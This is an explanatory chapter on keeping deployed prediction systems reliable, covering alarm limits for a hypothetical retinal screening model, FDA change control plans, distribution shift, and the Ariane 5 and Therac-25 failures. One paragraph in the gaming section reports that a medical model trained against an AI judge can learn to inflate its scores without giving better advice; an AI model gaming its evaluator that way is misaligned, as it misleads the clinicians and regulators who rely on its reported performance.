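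When doctors act on a model's warnings, the model can look less accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, 60 of whom would do so without treatment, and doctors prevent half of those cases. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the warnings appear to be right 30% of the time instead of 60%. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may rate such patients as fairly safe and stop flagging them. The hospital can record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate depends on assumptions. Leaving some flagged patients untreated would give a clearer answer but would usually be unethical. The retinal clinic mostly avoids this problem because a specialist examines the eye before treating it.

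### Setting an alarm limit

In the specialist clinic, specialists normally confirm 69% of the model's referrals. If the model refers 200 patients a month, chance alone moves that figure up and down, with a standard error of

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 200) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

A common choice is to put the lower alarm limit three standard errors below the normal figure, which here is about 59%. If nothing changes, the alarm will sound by chance only about once in 60 years.

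However, the three-standard-error limit is slow to detect small declines. If the true share of correct referrals falls to 64%, the monthly figure has only about an 8% chance of dropping below 59%, so the clinic would wait about a year on average for an alarm. A limit two standard errors below normal, at about 62%, would detect the same decline in about three months and cause a false alarm roughly every four years. For a clinic that can investigate an alarm in a day or two, the tighter limit seems clearly better. The clinic could also pool six months of referrals, which would raise the three-standard-error limit to 65% and give about a three-in-four chance of detecting the decline.

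A change in the patients can set off an alarm even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if the share of clinic patients with the disease fell from 20% to 15%, specialists would confirm only about 61% of referrals.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a fault made the model refer too few people, its sensitivity might fall to 70% and its specificity rise to 95%. Specialists would then confirm 78% of referrals, which looks like an improvement, but missed cases would triple from 20 to 60 per 1,000 patients. The clinic would notice only because the referral rate had fallen from 26% to 18%, below its 20% alarm limit. A clinic needs at least two alarms because a fault can improve one figure while worsening another.

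Each alarm also needs an owner, a deadline and an interim measure. For example, the clinic might have a grader check every unreferred patient until someone finds the cause. Restoring an older version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the clinic has bought a worse camera.

### Slow change in a fixed setting

A model's performance can decline even if its code and setting stay the same. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate flu activity in the United States before official figures based on doctor visits came out. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported in Science that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official figures three weeks old would have been a better guide to current flu levels. They suspected that one cause was Google's changes to its search engine, which altered what people searched for.

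This decline was easy to detect because the official figures kept arriving. If a model's errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the chance of eight overestimates in a row is 1 in 256. An alarm for long runs of errors in one direction can therefore catch a steady bias before any single error is large enough to exceed an ordinary limit.

Other models continue to perform well for years. Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals, and in 2017 reported how each performed on nine later years of records. All seven continued to rank patients about equally well, but all came to overestimate the risk. That error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network models. These results show why a clinic should monitor ranking separately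 from calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. Because the tests used past records, they don't show how doctors' responses to the models would have changed the results.

Continued training can even improve a system in use, as with Google's cooling controller, whose savings grew over its first nine months. But sometimes it makes sense to stop using a system. *Statement 23*, part of an Australian government standard for AI in public agencies, lists degraded performance and a change of setting among the reasons an agency may refine or retire a model. Retirement also takes planning, because if the community programme switches its model off on a Friday, it needs someone available to grade 500 photographs on Monday.

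### Agreeing on updates in advance

Retraining is the usual remedy when a model's performance slowly declines, but the retrained model is a new version and may be worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every year could therefore have to apply every year. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

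FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), finalised that December, explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The version reissued in August 2025 keeps the same three parts. Plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow that plan.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and its expected performance. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The agency suggests three types: better performance from retraining on new data, new inputs or compatible equipment, and certain changes to use, such as adapting a device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it will make changes, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every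 site will get the same version. For the retinal model, the list might include yearly retraining and support for one new make of camera.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, in four parts:

- **Data management:** where new data will come from, how specialists will establish the correct answers, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the developers.
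- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a change.
- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what they will be told, and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. FDA allows another test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a disk error corrupted the images. But it also gives a determined manufacturer a reason to keep looking for excuses to retest, and every extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

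FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose each update to the retinal model were allowed to be up to three percentage points less sensitive than the version before it. Five updates could then lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any single update failing. Comparing each version with the original prevents this gradual decline.

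In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's April update shows why this matters, because its parts had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

A manufacturer can't use a plan to change a device's intended use; that change requires a new application. It also generally can't use a plan to change the indications for use, meaning the condition and patients for which FDA authorised the device, because the agency finds it hard to judge such changes in advance. FDA allows narrow exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA will generally regard the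 device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

In a January 2025 webinar, FDA illustrated which changes need a new application, using the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an injected drug. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new application, but needs one for a version used with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't mention dosing.

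The manufacturer, not FDA, proposes the acceptance criteria, and the agency reviews them with the rest of the plan. This is still considerably better than a purely internal threshold, because an outsider has agreed to the pass mark before anyone knows the new version's score.

### One update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA, the maker of Fibresolve, tested a second version under an authorised plan. The new version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software runs the first version instead.

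The new version of Fibresolve had to show sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, the same thresholds as the first version. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. A sensitivity threshold of 30% can be acceptable because doctors use Fibresolve as an aid before invasive tests, and a correct positive result may spare a patient a surgical biopsy.

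IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The second version detected 37 of the 83 people with the disease, and the first detected 34. Of the 217 people without it, the second version correctly cleared 191 and the first 188. The difference in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1, so the update passed by a wide margin. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are not statistically significant.

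The ten-point margin seems generous. The first version's sensitivity was 41%, so an update could lose nearly a quarter of its detections and still fall within the margin. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if IMVARIA uses these patients again to test later versions, its developers will gradually learn what works on this particular group. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. The agency also wants newer data to supplement or replace older data, and these patients came from registries and trials between 2005 and 2018. The test shows that the second version is about as good as the first on those patients, but not whether either version performs worse on current patients.

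Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, so the figure evidently depends on which devices researchers count.

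Dabek and colleagues also checked the public documents on each plan for four elements. They found a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. An element missing from the public documents may still be in the confidential plan that FDA reviewed. But hospitals can't see that plan, so for more than a quarter of these devices they have no complete public outline of how the product may change. The percentages also don't measure quality, because a protocol with a weak acceptance criterion counts the same as one with a demanding one.

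### Pressure and gaming

The people who have to enforce a threshold may badly want to release the product. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition between leading AI companies rewards rapid deployment over careful evaluation, and that a company which neglects safety may win in the short term while society bears the harm. The GPT-4o episode fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI had no written threshold for sycophancy, and when the figures supported release but some of its experts had doubts, it went with the figures, which also suited its business interests.

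Companies can also meet a threshold without achieving its purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Gaming a threshold doesn't have to involve fraud. If the retinal clinic's manager must keep the share of referrals that are confirmed above 69%, she can raise the decision cut-off and refer only obvious cases. That share rises, but more patients with early disease go home undiagnosed.

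A newer version of the problem arises when one AI model grades another. A medical model trained to score well with an AI judge may learn to raise its scores without giving better advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites measurements of this in models trained on medical scoring guides, though much of the evidence comes from preprints. FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. The paper proposes that when a judge's scores lead a manufacturer to choose an update, clinicians should evaluate that update independently before it affects care.

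The simplest remedy for gaming is to keep test data secret from developers and replace it regularly. Pairing measures also helps. The clinic manager would find it much harder to game the confirmed share if she also had to report the miss rate in a random sample of unreferred patients. Neither remedy helps much if the company can change the threshold, so it should also record every change, preferably in public, with the date, the reason and the approver's name.

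Outside auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but companies often restrict what they can see. Auditors also need an agreed standard. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that it was fair because its scores were calibrated across groups. More auditing couldn't settle the dispute because the two sides had chosen different thresholds to audit against.

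The strongest remedy is to give an outside body the power to block a release. FDA has that power over medical devices, whereas OpenAI needed nobody's permission to update ChatGPT. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so requiring a full review of every chatbot update would be slow. Something like FDA's change plans would suit such products better. The company and the outside body would agree on the tests and pass marks once, the outside body would hold the test data, and any update that passed could be released the same day.

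## Why good performance in one setting does not guarantee it in another

An FDA change plan covers a new version of a model in a familiar setting. The community programme wants the opposite, which is to use the same version of the retinal model in a new setting. The model has already shown 90% sensitivity and specificity in the specialist clinic, so its developers might reasonably ask why they should test it again. The argument for doing so has four steps:

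1. The evidence that a system meets a threshold comes from particular data and particular users, and the threshold itself reflects particular costs of error.
2. A new setting changes at least one of these.
3. Nobody can usually know how much the change matters without examining the system in the new setting.
4. The system therefore needs fresh evidence before people rely on it there.

The first step holds because a confidence bound describes only patients like those in the sample. The second is hard to dispute because no two clinics have identical patients, although the differences may be too small to matter. Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Developers can work out some effects of moving a model to a new setting in advance, and there is good evidence that models that outperform others in one setting tend to outperform them in the next.

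### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of research on diabetic eye screening, lists several sources: the camera, the way staff take the photograph, the patients' age and ethnicity, how common severe disease is, and how graders decide on the right answer.

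When inputs shift (covariate shift), the mix of photographs changes, but any given photograph is as likely as before to show a diseased eye. In the earlier cataract example, the model caught 95% of diseased patients with clear eyes and 45% of those with cataracts, who made up a tenth of the clinic's diseased patients. Suppose cataracts affect 40% of diseased patients in the community. Sensitivity there is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%, or 75%. The model handles each kind of photograph as well as it did in the clinic, but its sensitivity falls below the 85% threshold.

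In a prevalence shift (prior shift), diseased and healthy eyes each look as they did before, but their proportions change, as in the fall from 20% to 2%.

The relation between input and outcome can also change (concept shift), so that the same photograph has a different right answer. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares retinal models across ten public datasets and has to separate "any" diabetic retinopathy from "referable" retinopathy, which excludes the mildest grade unless there may be swelling at the centre of the retina. Suppose the clinic's graders counted mild disease, but the community programme wants only referable cases. If half of the programme's 20 patients with disease have the mild form, and the model flags both forms equally often, nine of its 18 correct referrals become false alarms, and the share of referrals that are right falls from 16% to 8%.

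Researchers don't use these names consistently. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* uses "label shift" for a change in grading rules, whereas *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a change in how common each outcome is. Correcting for one of these changes does not correct for the other. Moving a system to a new setting usually involves several shifts at once.

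### What lower prevalence does to a score

The effect of prevalence is a matter of arithmetic if nothing else changes. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A positive result multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for the retinal model. This gives the same shares of correct referrals as the table at the start:

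Clinic: 0.20/0.80 = 1/4, and 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, so the probability is 2.25/3.25 = 69%

Community: 0.02/0.98 = 1/49, and 1/49 × 9 = 0.184, so the probability is 0.184/1.184 = 16%

The model's scores change meaning in the same way. Suppose they are calibrated in the clinic, so that half of the patients with a score of 50% have the disease. Moving the model to the community multiplies the odds of disease at every score by (1/49) / (1/4), or 4/49. A patient there with a score of 50% has a 7.5% chance of having the disease.

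If a missed case is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the programme should refer anyone whose true risk is at least 5%, which is odds of 1/19. To find the matching score, the developers reverse the correction:

score odds = 1/19 × 49/4 = 0.645, so the score is 0.645/1.645 = 39%

A programme that kept the clinic's 5% cut-off on the uncorrected score would refer people whose true risk was about 0.4%, in effect treating a missed case as 233 times as bad as a false alarm.

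Developers can do this calculation before the first community patient arrives, so the third step of the argument does not hold for every change. But the right cut-off depends heavily on the prevalence and on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and somebody has to find out both. If prevalence in the community is 1% instead of 2%, the right cut-off is 57%. If prevalence is 2% but a missed case is 38 times as bad as a false alarm, because nobody else will examine the patient that year, the cut-off is 24%.

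The calculation also assumes that diseased eyes look the same in the community as in the clinic, which is probably wrong. Many patients reach a specialist clinic because somebody has already noticed a problem, whereas screening finds disease earlier, when the signs are fainter. Sensitivity would then be lower in the community, and correcting the scores for prevalence (a form of recalibration) wouldn't restore it.

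### A mathematical bound on the new error rate

Learning theorists have looked for a guarantee that covers any kind of shift. A well-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It limits a model's error rate in the new setting:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The old error is the model's error rate in the setting where its developers tested it, 10% for the retinal model.

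The distance d measures how much the two settings can differ for models of the kind the developers are using. Any two such models give different answers for the same photograph at some rate in the clinic and at some rate in the community. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. Developers can estimate it without diagnoses by training a classifier to tell clinic photographs from community ones, and the better the classifier does, the larger the distance.

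The last term, λ, is the sum of the clinic and community error rates for the single model that does best across both settings. When λ is large, no one model works well in both, perhaps because the disease is defined differently in each. Developers then can't expect to succeed by training on clinic data alone.

The bound explains when a model can work in a new setting, but it can rarely be used to certify a real system. A classifier could probably tell the clinic's images from the community's almost perfectly by their colour. That would put d close to 2, and the bound on the error rate would then exceed 100%. The colour difference may be harmless, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

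Estimating d from a sample also adds a margin to the bound. With m photographs from each place, and models whose complexity (the "VC dimension") is v, the margin at 95% confidence is

4 × √((2v × ln(2m) + ln 40) / m)

For simple linear classifiers that use 1,000 measurements from each image, 100,000 photographs from each place give a margin of about 200 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 260 million from each place. Neural networks are usually far more complex than these classifiers.

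Nobody can measure λ without diagnoses from the new setting, and a programme that has those could measure the model's errors directly. Even a tight bound would limit the overall error rate, when the programme needs a limit on missed cases. If 2% of people have the condition, a model that refers nobody has an error rate of 2%, so it could miss every case and still meet a guarantee of no more than 10% errors.

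### Shortcuts and underspecification

In the cataract example, the model looks for signs of disease but sometimes has trouble detecting them. A model may instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in every setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer model that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was good evidence of cancer in the training images. The ink would be missing in ordinary use, where the model is supposed to help doctors make that judgement.

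The retinal model could come to rely on a similar clue. Suppose the clinic's photographers give pupil-widening drops mainly to patients they are worried about. The model may learn to associate wide pupils with disease, and it will do well on any test with clinic patients because the photographers follow the same practice with them. In the community, where a nurse gives drops to nobody, the clue is missing and sensitivity falls. Testing the model on another thousand clinic patients would measure its performance in the clinic more precisely, but would not show how well it works in the community.

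*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts researchers have found.

A model uses the ink because this improves its score in the old setting, so retraining it on the same images would probably produce the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues describe a less predictable problem called underspecification, in which a training process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the old setting but reach their answers differently. The developers get one of these models more or less by chance, and they can't tell which one from their usual test.

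D'Amour and colleagues showed this with a model for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start the final stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not seem to fully explain the difference. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

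The effect was larger in everyday photographs. Fifty copies of one image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

This matters for anyone who retrains a model after it has worked in a new setting. If the community programme tests one copy and the developers later send it a retrained copy with the same clinic score, the programme's test results apply only to the first copy.

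### The portability trap

Suppose two community programmes use the same camera and see the same kind of patients, with the same prevalence. Their photographs are statistically indistinguishable, and the model is equally accurate in both. A specialist visits one programme every week, while patients in the other have to travel for a day to see the nearest specialist and pay for the trip themselves.

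A needless referral does much more harm in the second programme. If a missed case there is only five times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times, the true risk at which a patient should be referred rises from 5% to 17%. And if most patients can't afford the journey, even a correct referral may not help them.

Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the portability trap. Designers fall into it when they reuse a tool built for one social context without understanding how it could mislead or harm people in another. Selbst and colleagues trace the mistake partly to the training of programmers, who learn to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the same habit by classifying problems according to their mathematical form. It treats predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who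 will be a bad employee as the same task of sorting people into two groups.

Errors have different consequences in different tasks. When software screens job applications, a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview, and a false negative ends a qualified applicant's chance at the job. When a court uses software to predict reoffending, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Some judges follow a risk score, some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for certain defendants, so a guarantee about the scores may not hold for the judges' decisions. Selbst and colleagues add that fairness concerns can differ even between two courts that use the same kind of tool.

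Technical methods for adapting a model to new data treat a new context as a change in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them. In the example of the two programmes, none of these has changed.

Selbst and colleagues support their argument with concepts and examples, but they don't measure how often the trap causes harm. As a developer might point out, the cut-off calculation can also include travel costs and waiting times. But somebody has to ask about them first, and a developer who only compares the photographs will have no reason to.

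### Predicting the new score from the old one

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, present the best evidence against the third step of the argument. They trained more than 3,000 models, most of them to recognise images, and measured their accuracy on data similar to the training data and on data that differed from it. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably rescaled axes, the models often fell close to a straight line. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years. The same line fitted old and new types of model, and models trained on different amounts of data.

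When the pattern holds, the better model in the old setting is also the better one in the new setting. It usually still loses accuracy in the move. Miller and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified mathematical setting, where

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and k depends on how much the shift moves the two groups closer together or spreads out each group. With k = 0.7, as in one of the paper's simulations, a model with 90% accuracy in the old setting has about 82% in the new one, and a model with 95% falls to about 88%. The second model is still more accurate, but a team with a threshold of 85% would pass both models in the old setting and only the second in the new one.

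Estimating k requires testing several models in the new setting. A community programme that has already evaluated nine retinal models might therefore need only a smaller test of the tenth. A programme considering its first model has no earlier results from which to estimate the line.

The pattern also failed in a case much like the retinal one. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

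Models that score better in the old setting sometimes do worse in the new one, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found with real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, a developer who picks the top scorer in the old setting will miss the best model for the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows one way this can happen, when a model with shortcuts available to it also memorises wrong labels in its training data. In the experiment with satellite images, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the model had memorised the wrong labels. Retinal datasets are at some risk of this reversal because graders often disagree about the same photograph.

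Models that are more accurate in the old setting can also be more accurate on average in the new one, yet less accurate for some groups of examples within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test collections for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Some groups made up more than half of the new data, and the researchers report correlations as low as −0.9 between accuracy in the old setting and accuracy on these groups. Chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the model with the best average performance in one setting could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the data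 in another.

A method that searches for exceptions will find some, so these percentages shouldn't be read as the probability that a given patient is worse off. But many of the groups make medical sense, which would be unlikely by chance alone, and the researchers separated out examples that were hard for every model.

The straight lines may also be partly due to the choice of tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most of the leading test collections don't include the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful. A test of the skin cancer model at a second hospital where doctors also use ink would have the same weakness, since the shortcut would keep working.

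### Whether larger pretrained models narrow the gap

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad collection of data, and adapt it to their task. There are good reasons to expect such models to perform better in new settings, and some do. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best image models now match or beat the best human observers at recognising distorted pictures, a task at which people used to do better. It also notes that many older tests are no longer new to these models, because the models were trained on data from the whole web. Broad training helps partly by making more settings familiar, so a developer needs to know whether the training data included anything like the community's photographs.

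A larger model can also have an advantage that the old test doesn't show. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) adapted language models to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. The larger of two adapted Qwen3 models, ten times the size of the other, was only 0.014 nats better on experiments like those in its training data, but 0.104 nats better on unfamiliar ones (a nat is a unit of prediction error). A team that looked only at the familiar experiments would have concluded that size hardly mattered.

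In medical imaging, a model's size seems to matter less than the data it learned from. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested tissue-sample models that differed in size by more than a thousandfold and found only weak correlations between size and robustness, from 0.15 to 0.55. The variety of the training data and the model's design mattered more. Restrepo and colleagues found no reliable gain on retinal photographs from increasing the medical model MedGemma from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

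Specialised training isn't a reliable guide to performance either. Restrepo and colleagues scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). General image models averaged 0.83, and image models pretrained on eye images averaged 0.67. The gap was widest on the only dataset of photographs taken with a mobile device, the kind of equipment a community programme might use. But medical training greatly helped models that also handle language, so neither result applies to both kinds of model.

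Loza and colleagues tested nine foundation models for tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The models lost between 0.003 and 0.060 of AUC when the data shifted, depending on the type of shift. The largest loss came when models that predict high lead levels in children's blood were moved between households with different levels of poverty. Models that scored higher in the old setting generally still scored higher in the new one, as Miller's pattern would suggest, but their losses were no smaller. A loss of 0.003 is negligible, so moving a model doesn't always harm its performance. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. It doesn't change when prevalence changes, so it wouldn't reveal the problem that moved the retinal model's cut-off from 5% to 39%.

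*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) is the closest test of the retinal example. Using a pretrained retinal model and data from 8,524 Brazilian patients, Tang trained classifiers for 12 tasks on photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on photographs from a Nikon.

| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy (AUC) | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema (AUC) | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.909 |
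| Hypertensive retinopathy (AUC) | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage (AUC) | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy (agreement with specialists) | 0.692 | 0.527 |

A developer who assumed that performance would carry over to the new camera would have been right about detecting diabetic retinopathy but badly wrong about haemorrhage, although the estimates for haemorrhage are imprecise. The three tasks in the table with the lowest Canon scores lost the most, but a task's Canon score was not enough to predict how much it would lose. Detecting an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, had almost the same Canon score as detecting hypertensive retinopathy (0.871 against 0.864), yet it fell only to 0.850 on the Nikon. The Canon scores were also a poor guide to which classifier would grade severity best on the Nikon. The one Tang selected using Canon data fell from 0.692 to 0.527,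 while another rose from 0.662 to 0.716.

The cameras may not be the whole cause. Nearly 19% of the Nikon photographs were of inadequate quality, compared with 9% of the Canon ones, mostly because they didn't show the right part of the eye. Tang couldn't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of image quality. The distinction matters to an engineer who wants to fix the problem, but less to a programme that wants to know whether the model works with its own camera and staff.

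### Estimates that need no diagnoses

Some researchers are trying to predict robustness without any data from the new setting. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae and Yoo (2026) calculate statistics from a model's weights. Across all 116 models, a single statistic was only weakly related to robustness. When they grouped the models by design and training method and chose the best statistic for each group, it correctly identified the more robust model in 92% of pairs. They measured this on the same models they had used to choose the statistics, so the method will probably do worse on new ones. A ranking also can't establish that a model meets a threshold, because the most robust of five models may still miss too many patients.

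Other methods use data from the new setting but don't need the right answers. The community programme could collect photographs for a week and estimate the model's accuracy from the pattern of its scores, without waiting for specialists to examine anyone. *ALSA* (2025) describes one such method, whose average error stayed below ten percentage points on every dataset tested. The paper acknowledges that no method of this kind can be right under all conditions. A change in grading rules, for example, could change the model's accuracy without changing the photographs or the scores.

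The programme could use an estimate like this to detect a collapse in accuracy before any patient travelled to the hospital. But the retinal model passed its threshold in the clinic by only five points, so an estimate that may be off by almost ten points can't show that the model still passes in the community.

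## What happened when systems were moved

The retinal model's move to the community is hypothetical, but investigators have studied real cases of systems being moved to new settings. Two of the best documented involve conventional software, which follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. Investigators can often trace a failure in such software to particular lines of code, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

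### Ariane 5

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement so that the main computer can steer. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes what happened when European engineers took a system that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket and put practically the same one, including its software, into Ariane 5.

Part of the software aligned the system while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed the launch team to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The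 board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The new rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4, and its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. The alignment software calculated a number related to this speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. If the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 (an invented figure), it would have fit easily, but five times that is 50,000, which is too large.

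The programmers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might become too large but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three either couldn't physically grow too large or had a wide safety margin. This was true of the speed-related variable on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked that variable against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the system's specification.

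The supplier tested the equipment rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but never ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to simulate them in software instead, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number became too large and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error because the designers had been thinking of random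 hardware faults, which a backup handles well. The backup didn't help here because both units had the same design error.

The supplier could have fed the unit simulated Ariane 5 acceleration signals on the ground, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concludes that this would have exposed the fault. That conclusion is well supported, because engineers later reproduced the failure by running the software with the flight's actual trajectory. It might also have been enough for the specification to state the highest horizontal speed the software could handle, because someone could then have compared that limit with the planned flight path without running a test.

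### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces part of its software to two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were based on designs that could run without a computer. Their software made them more convenient to use, and hardware interlocks (devices that physically prevent unsafe operation) kept patients safe.

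The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. AECL reused software from both older machines but decided not to duplicate all their hardware interlocks, so software that had been a convenience on those machines now had to prevent overdoses.

In a March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. He also seems not to have known that the Therac-25 contained software from the Therac-20.

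AECL installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. It missed this one, which left part of the machine set for X-rays and part for electrons. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads on a small area in under a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The screen showed an underdose. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, another patient at the clinic received one in the same way and died within a month.

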